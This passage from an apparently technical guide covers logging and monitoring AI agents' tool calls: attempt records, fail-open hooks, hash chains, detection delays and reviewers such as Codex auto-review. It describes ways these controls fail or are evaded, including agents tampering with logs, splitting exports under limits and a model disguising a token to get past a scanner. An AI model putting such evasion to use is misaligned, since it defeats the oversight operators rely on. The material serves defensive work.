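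For the retailer, the gateway is the best place to write the main attempt record, because every sensitive call can pass through it and the agent cannot reach the gateway's log. The harness should still write its own record that includes the model and the session, and the database log can be used to check both. A harness hook and a kernel log work better together for a coding agent on a laptop, where many actions are local commands.

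### Joining the logs

The logs are much more useful if they all record the same identifier for each call. The harness sends the identifier with the request. The gateway copies it into its log entry and passes it on, and the tool server can attach it to the database query as a comment, which many databases keep in their query logs. If an agent could choose the identifier, it might reuse one from a harmless call.

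Kernel entries normally have no field for such an identifier, but they contain process numbers. The harness can log the number of the process it starts for a command, and an analyst can then trace that process's descendants. This also deals with the seven-to-one ratio, because all the processes a command starts belong to one call.

If a service can't store the identifier, an analyst has to match entries by time and may match the wrong ones. Suppose the clocks of the harness and the service can differ by up to a second in either direction, and calls arrive independently at an average rate of one every four seconds. There is then about a 39% chance that at least one unrelated call falls in the resulting two-second window. Matching on the tool and the table as well removes most of these false candidates, unless the agent makes many similar calls.

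Once the logs are joined, their disagreements become evidence:

- If the database log shows a read of the customer table and no other log has a matching attempt, the agent may have found a way around its tools, someone else may be using its credentials, or the hook may not be working. The retailer should look into this immediately.
- If the harness logged a request for ten rows and the database returned the whole table, either the connector translated the request badly or somebody altered a record.
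- If the harness logged an attempt that never reached the gateway, the harness may have refused the call or crashed before sending it. The outcome record usually settles which.
- If the harness logged a timeout and the service logged a success, the reply probably arrived too late, which is usually harmless unless the agent repeats the call.

Sysdig's technology chief, Loris Degioanni, goes further and argues that an agent's own account is not evidence, and that any disagreement between that account and the agent's actions is a detection. This is a fair point about logs that the model writes by calling a logging tool, and about its summaries of its work. It applies less to a harness hook, which copies the structured request that the harness is about to carry out. When a hook and a database disagree, a software fault is often the more likely explanation.

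The retailer also can't compare the logs until the slowest one arrives. If the database log arrives in 30-second batches, about 25 of the export's 85 megabytes may have been sent before the retailer can tell that an entry is missing. Comparing logs is a good way to find calls missing from the attempt log, but it can't replace that log.

### Keeping refused calls

Refused calls are worth logging even though they change nothing and leaving them out would make the log smaller. Surapani and colleagues argue that if a system blocks actions but cannot explain why, nobody can tell correct refusals from incorrect ones. When the retailer's policy blocks a change to 5,000 addresses, for example, the agent may have been following a hidden instruction, or an employee may have asked it to correct postcodes after a boundary change. The refused request, its arguments and the rule that blocked it are the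 evidence for deciding which happened.

Logged refusals also help investigators interpret the calls that follow. Suppose the policy refuses the export of all 250,000 customers, and the agent then requests 500 exports of 500 rows, each within the limit. The logged refusal lets an investigator, who would otherwise see only many small, permitted exports, see that the agent obtained in pieces what the policy had denied it as a whole.

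The log entry for a refused call should give the reason as a fixed code as well as a sentence. *OpenPort Protocol* uses different codes for a request outside the agent's permissions and for one that exceeded a rate limit. Analysts can then count the two separately, which is useful because a rate-limit refusal may only reflect heavy use. The component that refuses the call has to write the entry, since no later component receives the request. A retailer that logged only at the tool server would have no record of refusals by the gateway or the harness.

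### Limiting what the log exposes

Full arguments make an attempt record useful, but at the retailer they include customers' names, addresses and complaints. Surapani and colleagues warn that a complete log is itself worth stealing. The operator can reduce this risk by deciding, for each argument of each tool, whether to store it unchanged, replace it or leave it out.

For the export, the table, columns, row limit and destination should stay readable, because they show whether the call is dangerous and don't identify any customer. Passwords and access tokens should never enter the log, so shell commands need some care. Elastic leaves out file contents, prompts and model responses but logs the whole command line, where people sometimes type passwords. The harness has to redact such values before it writes the entry, because deleting them later does not remove copies already sent to other systems.

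Customer identifiers fall in between, because an investigator needs to know whether two calls concerned the same person but seldom needs the name. An ordinary hash protects them poorly. There are only ten billion ten-digit phone numbers, so a graphics card that computes a billion hashes a second could try them all in ten seconds. A keyed hash mixes in a secret key, so someone who steals the log without the key cannot test guesses. The same input still gives the same output, so an analyst can count how often an agent looked up one customer. The operator can also still check some rules by hashing the list of approved recipients with the same key and comparing the results with the log.

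Keyed hashes support only exact comparison, so they can't show that an address differs from an approved one by a single letter. They also remain personal data under EU law for a company that holds the key.

Long texts are better kept outside the main log. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026) recommends that the audit stream contain identifiers and hashes instead of users' raw text. In the trace format of *Guardrails as Infrastructure*, the record of a file-writing call contains the file's path and a reference to its contents, which are stored elsewhere. An operator can then restrict access to those contents more tightly and delete them sooner.

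Access limits matter for employees as well as customers, because a coding agent's log also records in detail how its user works. Elastic hid the fields from its general security staff and gave full access only to the small team that runs the system. Before the rollout, it published an internal page explaining what it collected, who could search it and why. By the company's own account, there were no objections to the principle.

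Retention periods can follow the same division. Elastic deletes the files on developers' machines after 30 days because its central system keeps the long-term copy. The retailer might keep full arguments for 30 days and the short entries, with hashed identifiers, for a year in case somebody discovers misuse late. At 40 megabytes a day, a year of short entries takes up about 15 gigabytes, so storage is no reason to delete them sooner.

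### What official texts require

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to technically allow the automatic recording of events over their lifetime (European Commission, *Article 12*). The recorded events must help to identify risks, monitor the system after its sale and oversee its operation. The article requires start and end times only for remote biometric identification, and only for each period of use, not each action within it. It doesn't mention tool calls or distinguish attempts from completions, but a refused or unfinished call can be relevant to identifying a risk, so there is a good argument for logging attempts under Article 12.

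The EU postponed these duties in July 2026. According to the amending regulation on EUR-Lex, they apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by Annex I. Systems already on the market by then generally fall under the rules only if their design later changes significantly. Surapani and colleagues stress that many agents will not count as high-risk, and that the Act requires outcomes such as traceability but does not prescribe an architecture. Article 12 probably does not apply to the retailer's customer-service agent.

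In the United States, the main reference is SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its control AU-2 requires an organisation to choose which types of event to log, document its reasons and review the choice regularly, as summarised in The Art of Service's *NIST SP 800-53 Rev 5 AU-2*. Control AU-3 requires each record to establish the event's type, time, location, source and outcome, and the identities involved, according to Tarleton's *AU-3*, a university's copy of the requirement.

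AU-3 fits an attempt record awkwardly, because the tool call has no outcome yet. The simplest solution is to define the request and the completion as separate event types under AU-2, and to give the request an outcome such as "received". NIST's discussion of AU-2, which STIGViewer reproduces, supports this reading, since it advises organisations to consider logging the steps of distributed transactions. But neither control requires this, and an organisation that logged only completions and documented its reasons could satisfy the wording of both.

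Advice written specifically for agents comes closer. Scientists, companies and government bodies that met in Singapore in May 2026 to agree on priorities for AI safety research also set out practices for managing agents. They ask developers to log tool calls with their parameters, outputs and outcomes, along with reasoning such as rejected plans. They also want authorised people to be able to reconstruct an agent's actions both during and after execution. A log written only when calls finish can't provide that for a call that is still running. However, the advice isn't binding and doesn't specify when the software should write each entry.

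## Keeping the log complete when writing fails or someone alters it

The retailer's harness or gateway waits for the log to confirm each attempt record before it runs the tool. But a logger can report success while the record is still only in its memory, where a crash would erase it. A record on disk is safer, but anyone who can write to that disk can still delete or change it.

### What "written" can mean

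A record may pass through four places on its way to safe storage, and logging software can confirm it at any of them.

| Where the record is at confirmation | What it survives | What can still destroy it |
|---|---|---|
| The logging program's own memory | A failure of the tool or of another program | A crash of the logging program |
| The operating system's buffer | A crash of the logging program | A power cut or a crash of the operating system |
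| The machine's disk, after a flush | A power cut and a restart | A failed disk, or the deletion of the whole machine |
| A disk on another machine | The loss of the first machine | The loss of both machines |

An ordinary file write usually puts a record only in the operating system's buffer, which Linux by default writes to disk after about 30 seconds. If the retailer's machine lost power 3 seconds into the export, the attempt record would probably be lost. A flush tells the operating system to write the data to disk immediately and confirm when it has finished. Some drives report success while the data is still in their own cache, so the operator should check that the drive protects this cache against power cuts.

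Agents often run in temporary containers, and the platform deletes a container's disk when the task ends. Flushing a record to that disk therefore does little to protect it, so it needs to reach another machine.

### What waiting for the disk costs

If a flush takes 2 milliseconds and a typical tool call takes 500, waiting for the attempt record adds 0.4% to the call's duration. If the harness also waits for the outcome record before it returns the result to the model, the total delay is 4 milliseconds, or 0.8%. Losing the attempt record may leave no trace of the call, but if only the outcome record is lost, the operator can still investigate the unmatched attempt, so the second wait is optional.

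Waiting for attempt records would add a total of 40 seconds to the retailer's 20,000 daily calls. But the same wait per call would triple the running time of an agent that reads 10,000 small files at 1 millisecond each, from 10 seconds to 30.

Flushing records one at a time also limits the log to 500 records a second. A busier operator can batch records by having the logger collect them for a window of length w, flush them together and then confirm them all. If windows follow a fixed clock and records arrive at random moments, each record waits w/2 on average before the flush begins. With a 10-millisecond window and a 2-millisecond flush, the average delay is 7 milliseconds and the longest is 12. The disk then does at most 100 flushes a second, but each can write dozens of records.

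Batching would not help the retailer. It logs 40,000 records a day, or about one every two seconds, so a 10-millisecond batch would nearly always contain a single record. If the window opens when the first record arrives, a lone record would also be delayed by the full 10 milliseconds.

All of this assumes that the logger confirms a record only after the flush. Many loggers confirm immediately and flush later, which makes calls faster but means that a crash can lose up to a full window of records. At 1,000 records a second and a window of one second, that is up to 1,000 records.

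### When no confirmation comes

If the log doesn't confirm a record, the harness can run the call anyway (fail-open) or refuse it (fail-closed).

Elastic chose a fail-open design for its coding agents' log, reasoning that developers uninstall anything that slows them down. At worst, a bug in the logging script causes a missing line. This design is sensible for a log that analysts mainly use to search past activity. Elastic also advises measuring how often the hooks fail, which helped it find faults after updates to the agent software.

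The argument for fail-open depends on logging faults being unrelated to what the agent is doing. If the retailer's logger were down at random 0.1% of the time, it would miss about 20 calls a day, nearly all harmless. But a runaway agent can fill the disk that holds its log, and an attacker who wants an unlogged export has good reason to stop the logger first. In those cases, the unlogged calls are likely to be more harmful than average.

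Failing closed avoids that problem but turns every logging fault into an outage, so an attacker who can fill a disk can shut down the retailer's customer service. Refusing a call can also do harm directly, for instance if the call would have revoked a stolen password.

Most software for coding agents fails open by default. According to the *Hooks* documentation for Cursor, the editor that Elastic monitored, an action goes ahead if the hook script crashes, times out or returns invalid JSON. If an operator sets `failClosed` to true for a hook, any of those failures blocks the action.

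A logging script that detects its own failure may still let the tool call run. Cursor blocks an action if the script ends with exit code 2, but it treats other non-zero codes as a broken hook and by default lets the action continue. Anthropic documents the same rule for Claude Code, and *Claude Code Hooks Explained* warns that the rule applies to exit code 1, which programs conventionally use to report an error. A script that finds the disk full and exits with 1 therefore lets the call through. The script has to catch the error and exit with 2 to block the call.

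Two reports on Cursor's forum show how easily a hook that should refuse an action can allow it:

- In *beforeShellExecution hook*, a malformed refusal from a user's script led Cursor to run the command. A reply on the forum accepted that this was a real fault and called fail-open the wrong default for security hooks.
- In *Hooks not firing. Cannot have guardrails*, an invisible character at the start of the input on Windows stopped a script from reading it, and the script's own error handling then answered "allow". The user's manual test had worked because the test input lacked that character.

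The `failClosed` setting probably couldn't have helped reliably in the Windows case, because the hook had returned a valid answer. The setting also has no effect if the hook never runs. Cursor's cloud agents sometimes begin in a read-only environment, and hooks don't run until the agent gets a writable one, so the agent can read a good deal before any hook runs.

### Choosing by consequence

Microsoft's Entrabot agent fails closed only for sensitive actions, such as adding someone to a chat, sending a message to another organisation or changing the agent's memory. Its instructions state that these actions do not proceed if the audit write fails. But Microsoft acknowledges that the logging function doesn't enforce this. The function raises an error if it cannot write, for example because the disk is full, and the calling code must catch the error and abort. If a developer writes code that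 catches the error and continues, that tool fails open, perhaps without the developer noticing.

Enforcing the rule in one place is safer. The gateway's dispatch function can require a receipt that the log issues only after it has stored the attempt record. Code that skips the logging step has no receipt and can't run the tool.

How the gateway responds to a missing receipt should depend on how much harm the call could do. For the retailer, a reasonable policy might be:

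| Call | Storage required before the tool runs | If the log doesn't confirm |
|---|---|---|
| Look up one order | Operating system's buffer | Proceed, keep the record in a backup file and alert the operator |
| Change one address or refund up to $50 | Local disk | Proceed for up to ten minutes with a backup file, then refuse |
| Export a table, email many customers, delete files or make a large refund | Local disk and another machine | Refuse |
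| Cancel an export or revoke a password | Whatever is still working | Proceed and alert a person immediately |

The gateway has to check the arguments as well as the tool's name to apply these rules. Without the ten-minute limit, a temporary exception for small refunds could last all weekend, and an agent stuck in a loop could issue thousands of them.

### Full queues and logging failures

A log can also fail by falling behind. If agents produce 300 records a second and the log can write only 100 a second, a queue with room for 10,000 records grows by 200 a second and is full after 50 seconds.

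Calls that must wait for storage slow down or time out, and the gateway refuses those that time out. For other calls, the operator has to choose between slowing the agents and dropping records. Slowing the agents is usually better, since customers will rarely notice an order look-up that takes an extra second. If the logger must drop records, dropping the oldest is risky, because an agent could make a small refund and then push its record out of the queue with thousands of look-ups. The logger should reserve part of the queue for consequential calls, drop new look-up records first, and later write an entry stating how many records it dropped and over what period. Investigators can then tell whether a gap in the log reflects low activity or missing records.

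Control AU-5 in NIST's SP 800-53 covers such failures. It requires an organisation to alert chosen people within a time limit it sets, and to take any further actions it has specified. NIST's examples include overwriting the oldest records, shutting down the system and no longer producing records. Optional additions include a warning before storage fills up, and a full or partial shutdown unless another way of logging is available. An organisation can therefore comply with either fail-open or fail-closed, as long as it decides in advance and somebody gets the alert. The alert should travel by a route that doesn't depend on the failed log or its disk.

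### Making alterations detectable

Even if a log survives every crash, an attacker, an employee or an agent can still delete or alter it. Greenblatt (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, found that agents in the July 2026 Hugging Face incident had tried to tamper with logs.

Software on a machine that an attacker controls can't reliably prevent changes to the machine's files, but it can make those changes detectable, which is called tamper evidence. The simplest form is a sequence number in every record. If the log contains numbers 1, 2 and 4, record 3 is missing. This catches accidental losses well, but someone who can delete record 3 can usually also renumber record 4.

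A hash chain makes this harder. Each record gets a hash that depends on the record's contents and on the previous record's hash:

```
h_i = H(h_(i-1), record_i)
```

Here H is the hash function, and the chain begins with an agreed value h_0. Changing any record changes its hash and every hash after it.

In a toy version, the log contains four attempt records for refunds of $40, $900, $25 and $60. Each hash is the last three digits of 7 × the previous hash + the refund in dollars, starting from h_0 = 1. The first hash is 7 × 1 + 40 = 47. The second is 7 × 47 + 900 = 1,229, which becomes 229. Someone then changes the $900 refund to $90.

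| Record | Stored hash | Hash recalculated after the change |
|---|---|---|
| 1: refund $40 | 47 | 47 |
| 2: refund $900, changed to $90 | 229 | 419 |
| 3: refund $25 | 628 | 958 |
| 4: refund $60 | 456 | 766 |

An auditor who recalculates the chain finds a mismatch at record 2. (The toy function is easy to fool, since a refund of $1,900 gives the same result as one of $900. With a real function such as SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find two records with the same hash.)

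The chain has three gaps, though, and a better hash function doesn't close any of them.

First, the person who changed record 2 can also replace the later hashes with 419, 958 and 766, which makes the log consistent again. Only an auditor who had noted the original final hash, 456, would detect the change.

Deleting records from the end of the log is even easier. If someone deletes record 4, the remaining hashes (47, 229 and 628) are still correct because none of the first three records depends on the fourth. The shortened log looks the same as one whose fourth record hasn't been written yet. This is a serious weakness for detecting misuse in progress, because the latest record is often the one an attacker most wants to remove.

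If an agent bypasses the gateway to make a $500 refund, the log has no record of the call and the hash chain stays unbroken. The chain can only show whether anyone has altered the recorded calls. To find unrecorded calls, the operator needs another source, such as the payment service's own list of refunds.

Keeping a separate chain for each session creates a similar problem, because someone can delete a session's whole file without breaking a link in any other chain. The gateway should keep one chain across all sessions, or copy each session's latest hash into a common chain.

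### Keys that change over time

An attacker can recalculate the toy chain because its formula needs no secret. A keyed hash needs one, but a key stored on the logging machine is available to anyone who takes over that machine. In 1997 Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee proposed a way to limit the damage, in which the key keeps changing and the machine forgets the old ones:

1. The logger and a separate verifier start with the same secret key, k_1.
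2. The logger uses k_1 to compute a tag for record 1.
3. It then computes the next key, k_2 = H(k_1), and erases k_1.
4. It repeats this for each record, while the verifier keeps k_1 somewhere safe.

An intruder who takes over the machine after record 4 finds only k_5. A hash function is practically impossible to run backwards, so the intruder can't recover k_2 and make a valid tag for a changed record 2. The verifier can compute every key from k_1 and check the whole log. This protection for entries made before a break-in is called forward integrity. *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1999) describes a method that takes little computation and also prevents the intruder from reading the earlier entries.

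Changing the key for each record partly solves the problem of records deleted from the end of the log. An intruder who deletes records 3 and 4 can't continue the log from record 2, because the next valid tag needs k_3, which the intruder doesn't have. The intruder can only leave the log without new entries. If the logger writes a routine entry every minute, even when no agent is active, the verifier will detect the gap within a minute or so. However, an intruder who holds k_5 can leave the earlier records alone and forge everything from record 5 onwards, and checking the tags won't reveal it.

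### Tree-based logs and outside checks

*Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) assumes, unlike forward integrity, that the logger may be dishonest from the beginning. Auditors must therefore repeatedly require the logger to prove that the log still contains what it contained before. A logger that knows nobody will check a record can change it without risk, so under the paper's definition, a log that nobody audits isn't tamper-evident.

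These audits take a lot of work with a simple chain, because the auditor must process every record between two points. A tree requires much less. With four records, as transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures* illustrates, the logger hashes each record, hashes the results in pairs, and then hashes the two pair hashes into a single value called the tree head. To prove that the $900 refund, record 2, is in the log, the logger supplies that record, the hash of record 1 and the joint hash of records 3 and 4. The auditor computes the tree head from these and compares it with the published one.

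Doubling the number of records adds one hash to the proof. For a log of 80 million events, Crosby and Wallach report a 3-kilobyte proof from their prototype, compared with 800 megabytes of data for a classic chain. The prototype processed 1,750 events a second on one processor core, or 10,500 when other hardware produced the signatures. The logger can also prove that a later tree head includes everything under an earlier one. It can't produce that proof if it has rolled the log back, dropped some records and continued.

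This works only if the auditors already have the earlier tree head. In Crosby and Wallach's design, the programs that submit events therefore pass each signed tree head to the auditors immediately. Otherwise the logger could show different auditors different histories.

The retailer probably doesn't need a tree for its own checks. An ordinary computer can recalculate the chain for a year of records, about 15 gigabytes, in a few minutes. A tree becomes useful if an outside auditor needs to verify a few disputed refunds without seeing other customers' records.

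With either structure, the retailer needs to anchor the log regularly, which means copying the latest hash to a place that nobody who controls the log can change, such as another department's account, an auditor's server or a public timestamping service. If the retailer anchors once a minute, an attacker can rewrite or cut off only the records added since the last anchor, about 14 on average, without contradicting that anchor. Before an export or a mass email, the gateway can anchor the attempt record immediately.

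### An example built for agents

*Agent Flight Recorder* combines these methods in a prototype for AI agents. It adds each event to a hash chain, builds a tree for every 100 events and links each tree to the previous one:

```
R_t = H(M_t, R_(t-1))
```

M_t is the head of tree number t, and R_t is the hash that the prototype publishes on a blockchain, a public ledger that no single organisation controls. The ledger receives only hashes, never the events. The chain, too, covers short entries that each contain a hash of a call's full details, so the retailer could delete full arguments after 30 days, as it plans to, without breaking the chain.

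The hashing takes very little time. The prototype took a median of about 48 microseconds to record an event, compared with 20 for a plain log, and used 512 bytes per event instead of 272. Closing each batch of 100 took longer, up to about 30 milliseconds with the signature for the ledger, though a production system could do this in the background. The paper doesn't report flushing each event to disk. At the 2 milliseconds assumed earlier, a flush would take about 40 times as long as the prototype took to record an event, so durable storage is likely to add much more time than tamper evidence.

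In tests on a log of 10,000 artificial events, the researchers edited and deleted records at ten positions. The chain alone detected nine of the ten edits and nine of the ten deletions, and both misses were at the last record, as in the toy example. Adding the trees raised detection to 100%. But 10,000 events divide evenly into batches of 100, so the last event was always in a finished batch. The tests therefore give little evidence about whether the log would reveal tampering before a batch closes. At the retailer, 100 calls take about seven minutes, which is more than enough time to run a 90-second export and remove its record.

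Smaller batches shorten that period. With batches of ten, the retailer would publish a hash about every 43 seconds. Under the paper's assumed prices, this would cost around $4.60 a day on a network built on top of the Ethereum blockchain, compared with 46 cents for batches of 100. Publishing the hashes for batches of 100 on Ethereum's main network would cost nearly $1,400 a day.

*Agent Flight Recorder* recommends a public ledger mainly for disputes between organisations that haven't agreed on a neutral party. For internal audits, it describes a hash chain on storage that can't be overwritten as sufficient. This seems right for the retailer, since an auditor's server would give it nearly everything a blockchain would.

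The design's limits matter more than its overhead. It doesn't try to guarantee that every event reaches the recorder, and the log alone can't reveal that someone suppressed an event before the recorder added it. Each event holds both the requested action and its effects, so the prototype appears to write it only after the tool finishes. To catch the export at second 0, a developer would have to split the event into separate attempt and outcome records and chain both. The evidence is also fairly thin, since the only real agent activity in the evaluation was 38 events from coding tasks, which the researchers used to check the overhead.

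### Testing the log by breaking it

Most of the faults described in this section are invisible during normal operation, so the operator has to test for them by causing them deliberately in a copy of the system that can't reach real customers or money.

The tester should first stop the logger in the middle of a call. The attempt record should already be in storage, the tool should finish, and the harness should keep the outcome record and deliver it when the logger is running again. While the logger is down, a look-up should proceed and an export should fail. The tester should also kill the harness during a call and cut the machine's power just after the log has confirmed a record. If the record is missing after the restart, the log confirmed it before saving it to durable storage.

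Pausing the logger is a harder test than killing it. A dead logger usually causes an immediate error, but a paused one gives no reply, and a harness without a time limit will wait forever. The Cursor forum reports suggest two more cases to test, a malformed reply from the hook and an input the hook can't read. The tester should run these through the real agent software, because the manual test in the Windows case gave the wrong result.

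The next test is to fill the disk. The tester should check that a warning reaches a person before the disk is full, and that consequential calls stop. A full disk can also cut a record off halfway, so the software that reads the log must report the damaged line and continue with the next one. After freeing space, the tester should confirm that the log has an entry for the gap. The tester could also delete the latest record from a test log, since a checker that relies on the chain alone will not detect the deletion.

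The last test compares the log with the target service's own records, and the retailer should run it every day on the live system. If the payment service lists 1,312 refunds and the log has only 1,309 matching operations, three refunds need an explanation. They may have happened close to midnight and been recorded under different dates in the two systems, or an agent may have bypassed the gateway. The comparison should use operation identifiers wherever the service stores them, because the totals can still match if the log is missing one refund and contains one false record.

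On laptops, there may be no target service to compare the log with. Elastic treats a machine that remains active but stops sending events as a warning sign. It also recommends comparing the log with a separate inventory of installed agents, which can reveal machines that have never sent events.

Rare losses take many test calls to find. If the log loses 1% of records at random, 100 test calls have a 63% chance of including at least one loss, and 300 have a 95% chance. A program scheduled to make one harmless, labelled call every five minutes will make 288 calls a day, and will also reveal a complete failure of the log within minutes.

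## Choosing between checks before execution, live detection and later review

A complete log can't prevent harm if each entry reaches its readers too late. The detection delay, D, has five parts:

```
D = recording + transport + window + scoring + response
```

- Recording is the time from the agent's request until the log has stored an entry for it.
- Transport is the time the entry takes to reach the detector, including any wait in a batch.
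- Window is the time the detector waits for more entries, if it judges calls in groups. A rule that looks at one call at a time doesn't wait.
- Scoring is the time the detector takes to decide whether to raise an alert.
- Response is the time from the alert until a person or program can act on it.

Live detection can prevent harm only if the time from the agent's request to detection (D) is shorter than the time from the request to harm (H). The difference, H − D, is the time left to stop the call.

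### The export under four arrangements

For the retailer's export, H is 5 seconds. Suppose the retailer builds a live pipeline that takes 2 seconds in total. The table shows how long it takes to produce an alert that a person or an automated system can act on, and how much of the 85 megabytes has been exported by then.

| Arrangement | Recording | Transport | Window | Scoring | Response | Detection delay | Data already sent |
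|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempt record, a program responds | 0.1 s | 0.4 s | 1 s | 0.3 s | 0.2 s | 2 s | None |
| The same, but entries travel in 30-second batches | 0.1 s | up to 30.4 s | 1 s | 0.3 s | 0.2 s | up to 32 s | up to 27 MB |
| Attempt record, a person responds after 5 minutes | 0.1 s | 0.4 s | 1 s | 0.3 s | 300 s | about 302 s | 85 MB |
| Completion-only log, a program responds | 90.1 s | 0.4 s | 1 s | 0.3 s | 0.2 s | 92 s | 85 MB |

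The same pipeline raises an alert 3 seconds before any data leaves if the log records calls when they are attempted, but 2 seconds after the export has finished if the log records only completed calls. A faster detector would hardly help with the completion-only log, because 90 of the 92 seconds between the attempt and the alert pass before the log has an entry.

A program can cancel the export within three seconds, but a person can't read the alert and decide that quickly. If only a person is allowed to stop a call, live detection can't prevent this export, however good the log is.

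A late alert can still limit the damage because the export takes time, sending about 2,900 customers' records a second. If a program stopped the export after an alert at 32 seconds, about two thirds of the table would not be sent.

H lasts until nobody can undo the call's effect, which can be long after the call finishes. A refund may finish in 0.3 seconds, but if the payment service lets the retailer cancel it until the evening, H is several hours. Deleted files may be recoverable from last night's backup. An operator can therefore sometimes make live detection sufficient by adding a backup or a cancellation period instead of speeding up the detector.

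When each call looks harmless, the longest part of the delay can be the window over which a rule counts calls. Suppose the agent exports 500 rows every 2 seconds, and a rule raises an alert at the tenth export. The tenth export comes 18 seconds after the first, by which time the previous nine have taken 4,500 rows. This is less than 2% of the table, so the wait is probably acceptable here, but it wouldn't be for large payments.

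### Holding a call until a check has finished

When a check runs before execution, the tool doesn't start until the check ends, so a reviewer can take five minutes and still stop the export before any data is lost.

But a check before execution delays every call it covers, including harmless ones. The retailer's sessions average 20 calls, so a 3-second check on each call would add a minute to the average session. The check can also block a call only if a rule prohibits it, and the retailer's policy had no rule prohibiting the export.

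AEGIS, the firewall that Yuan and colleagues published in March 2026, shows how quick an automatic check can be. It works as follows:

1. A small library modifies the software through which the agent contacts its model. When a reply contains a tool call, the library suspends the agent and sends the tool's name and arguments to a gateway.
2. The gateway extracts all the text in the arguments, including text nested up to 32 levels deep. If it can't extract everything, it marks the call as suspicious.
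3. It compares the text with 22 patterns for known dangers, such as extra database commands hidden in a query or requests for password files. The arguments count for more than the tool's name, so a harmless name doesn't get a dangerous call through.
4. It applies the operator's own policies. It blocks a call that violates one, holds other high-risk calls for a person, and allows the rest.

AEGIS added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call over 1,000 consecutive calls on a local installation, and one call in 100 took longer than 23.1 milliseconds. At the median, the retailer's 20,000 daily calls would wait less than three minutes in total. A call held for review takes much longer, and the agent checks for the reviewer's answer only every 2 seconds.

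AEGIS blocked all 48 attacks in its test set and wrongly flagged 6 of 500 harmless calls, or 1.2%. All six were legitimate database queries with an "or" condition, which resembled a common attack. The perfect score is weaker evidence than it looks because the attacks used documented techniques similar to those the detection patterns cover. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that AEGIS may miss new variants. It also doesn't cover calls that bypass the modified software.

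AEGIS would probably miss the retailer's export. Its pattern for data theft looks for more than 5 kilobytes of content going to an outside web address, but the export's arguments contain only a few short values, such as a table name and an account number. The customer data travels from the database to the outside account without passing through the arguments. The retailer would have to add its own policy, such as one that blocks exports that have no row limit or whose destination isn't on an approved list.

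### A second agent as the reviewer

It is hard to write a fixed rule that determines whether a user wanted a particular action. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, a second AI agent can make that judgement. Codex works in a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits which files it can change and whether it can reach the network. It acts without review inside those limits but needs approval for anything outside them. In auto-review mode, requests for approval go to the second agent instead of a person.

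According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the reviewer normally sees the user's messages, the relevant tool calls and their results, and the exact action that Codex proposes. It doesn't see the main agent's hidden reasoning. If the reviewer denies the action, Codex receives the reason and an instruction not to pursue the same outcome by another route. Codex stops the current turn after three denials in a row, or ten within the last 50 reviews.

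*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and ran without review. The other 720 would each have interrupted a person in manual mode. Instead, an automatic reviewer approved 713 and denied seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

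Interrupting users less often can make a check safer as well as more convenient. Trębacz and colleagues report that users who face constant approval requests approve commands they don't understand, or switch to a mode without a sandbox. A sizable minority of users at OpenAI had pre-approved every command beginning with "python", which lets an agent do almost anything a program can do.

Limiting review to the sandbox boundary also saves time. Trębacz and colleagues don't report the delay, but if each review took 5 seconds, the 720 reviews would add an hour of waiting, and reviewing all 10,000 actions would add nearly 14 hours.

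In OpenAI's tests on artificial cases, the reviewer denied 90.3% of actions in which an agent overreached, for example by weakening security settings. It denied 99.3% of attempts to steal secrets, upload data or run an attacker's code after the agent had read hidden instructions. The second figure falls to 90.2% when the tests also include destructive deletions and data tampering, though Trębacz and colleagues consider most of the missed cases not serious enough to block.

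OpenAI also tested the reviewer on runs from the July 2026 Hugging Face intrusion, when auto-review was not active. It preliminarily found that the reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. This is encouraging, but OpenAI doesn't give the number of runs or the exact share of actions flagged. The reviewer also didn't deny any actions during the original runs, so the finding doesn't show what the agents would have tried after a denial.

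The reviewer does not see what happens inside the sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues do not regard auto-review as a guarantee of security, and they warn that a model hiding its intentions could write a request that looks harmless. For the retailer, which actions require review matters more than how accurate the reviewer is, because even an excellent reviewer will not see an export if the agent may use the export tool without asking.

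### Scoring records while the agent works

Live detection does not slow the agent down. Google Cloud sells a live detection service to companies that run agents on its platform. Its *Agent Anomaly Detection overview* describes how the service reads an agent's logs and traces separately from the agent's own work, so it adds no delay to tool calls.

The service has three layers. Fast statistical and machine-learning models first flag unusual sessions. A slower analysis then assesses whether each flagged session is a threat and gives a written explanation. The last layer examines individual tool calls in the session, including their parameters. Findings appear in Google Cloud's security dashboard under categories that include tool misuse, privilege abuse, endless loops and agents that abandon their assigned role.

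This layering saves computation because the heavier analysis runs only on what the lighter models flag. Srikumar and Nguyen cite a similar saving at Anthropic, whose classifiers for model outputs once added 23% to computing costs. Anthropic reduced this to about 1% by running a light check on everything and a heavier one on the small share that looked risky. But sessions that pass the light check never get the heavier one, which is a weakness of this approach.

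Google Cloud calls the service "near real-time" but gives no figure for the delay, which matters for a 90-second export. The service reads OpenTelemetry data, which usually arrives only after an operation ends. If the detector depends on that data, it can't flag the export before it ends. The retailer could test this by running a harmless but unusual export that takes several minutes and noting whether the finding appears before the export ends.

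The agent must also use Google Cloud's runtime and development kit, its logs must be in the United States, and the company must turn the analysis on. The logs must contain the agent's full prompts and responses, so a company that has deliberately kept those out would have to start logging them.

Operators who want to check calls to a few tools before execution, without building a second detector, can have the gateway hold those calls until the live pipeline has scored the attempt record. A 2-second wait makes a 90-second export take about 2% longer. If no score arrives, the gateway can refuse the call or send it to a person.

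### What later review does better

Later review can't stop the call it examines, but it can use evidence that didn't exist when the agent made the call. OpenAI describes a model that was trying to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem. A scanner blocked its request because it contained an authentication token, a string that works like a password. The model then split the token into two disguised fragments and rejoined them when its program ran. The sequence was plainly an attempt to get round the scanner, even though each step could look acceptable alone.

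A live monitor can also read the trajectory so far, and OpenAI built one that can pause a session. Only a later review can cover how the session ended and compare the whole session with thousands of others.

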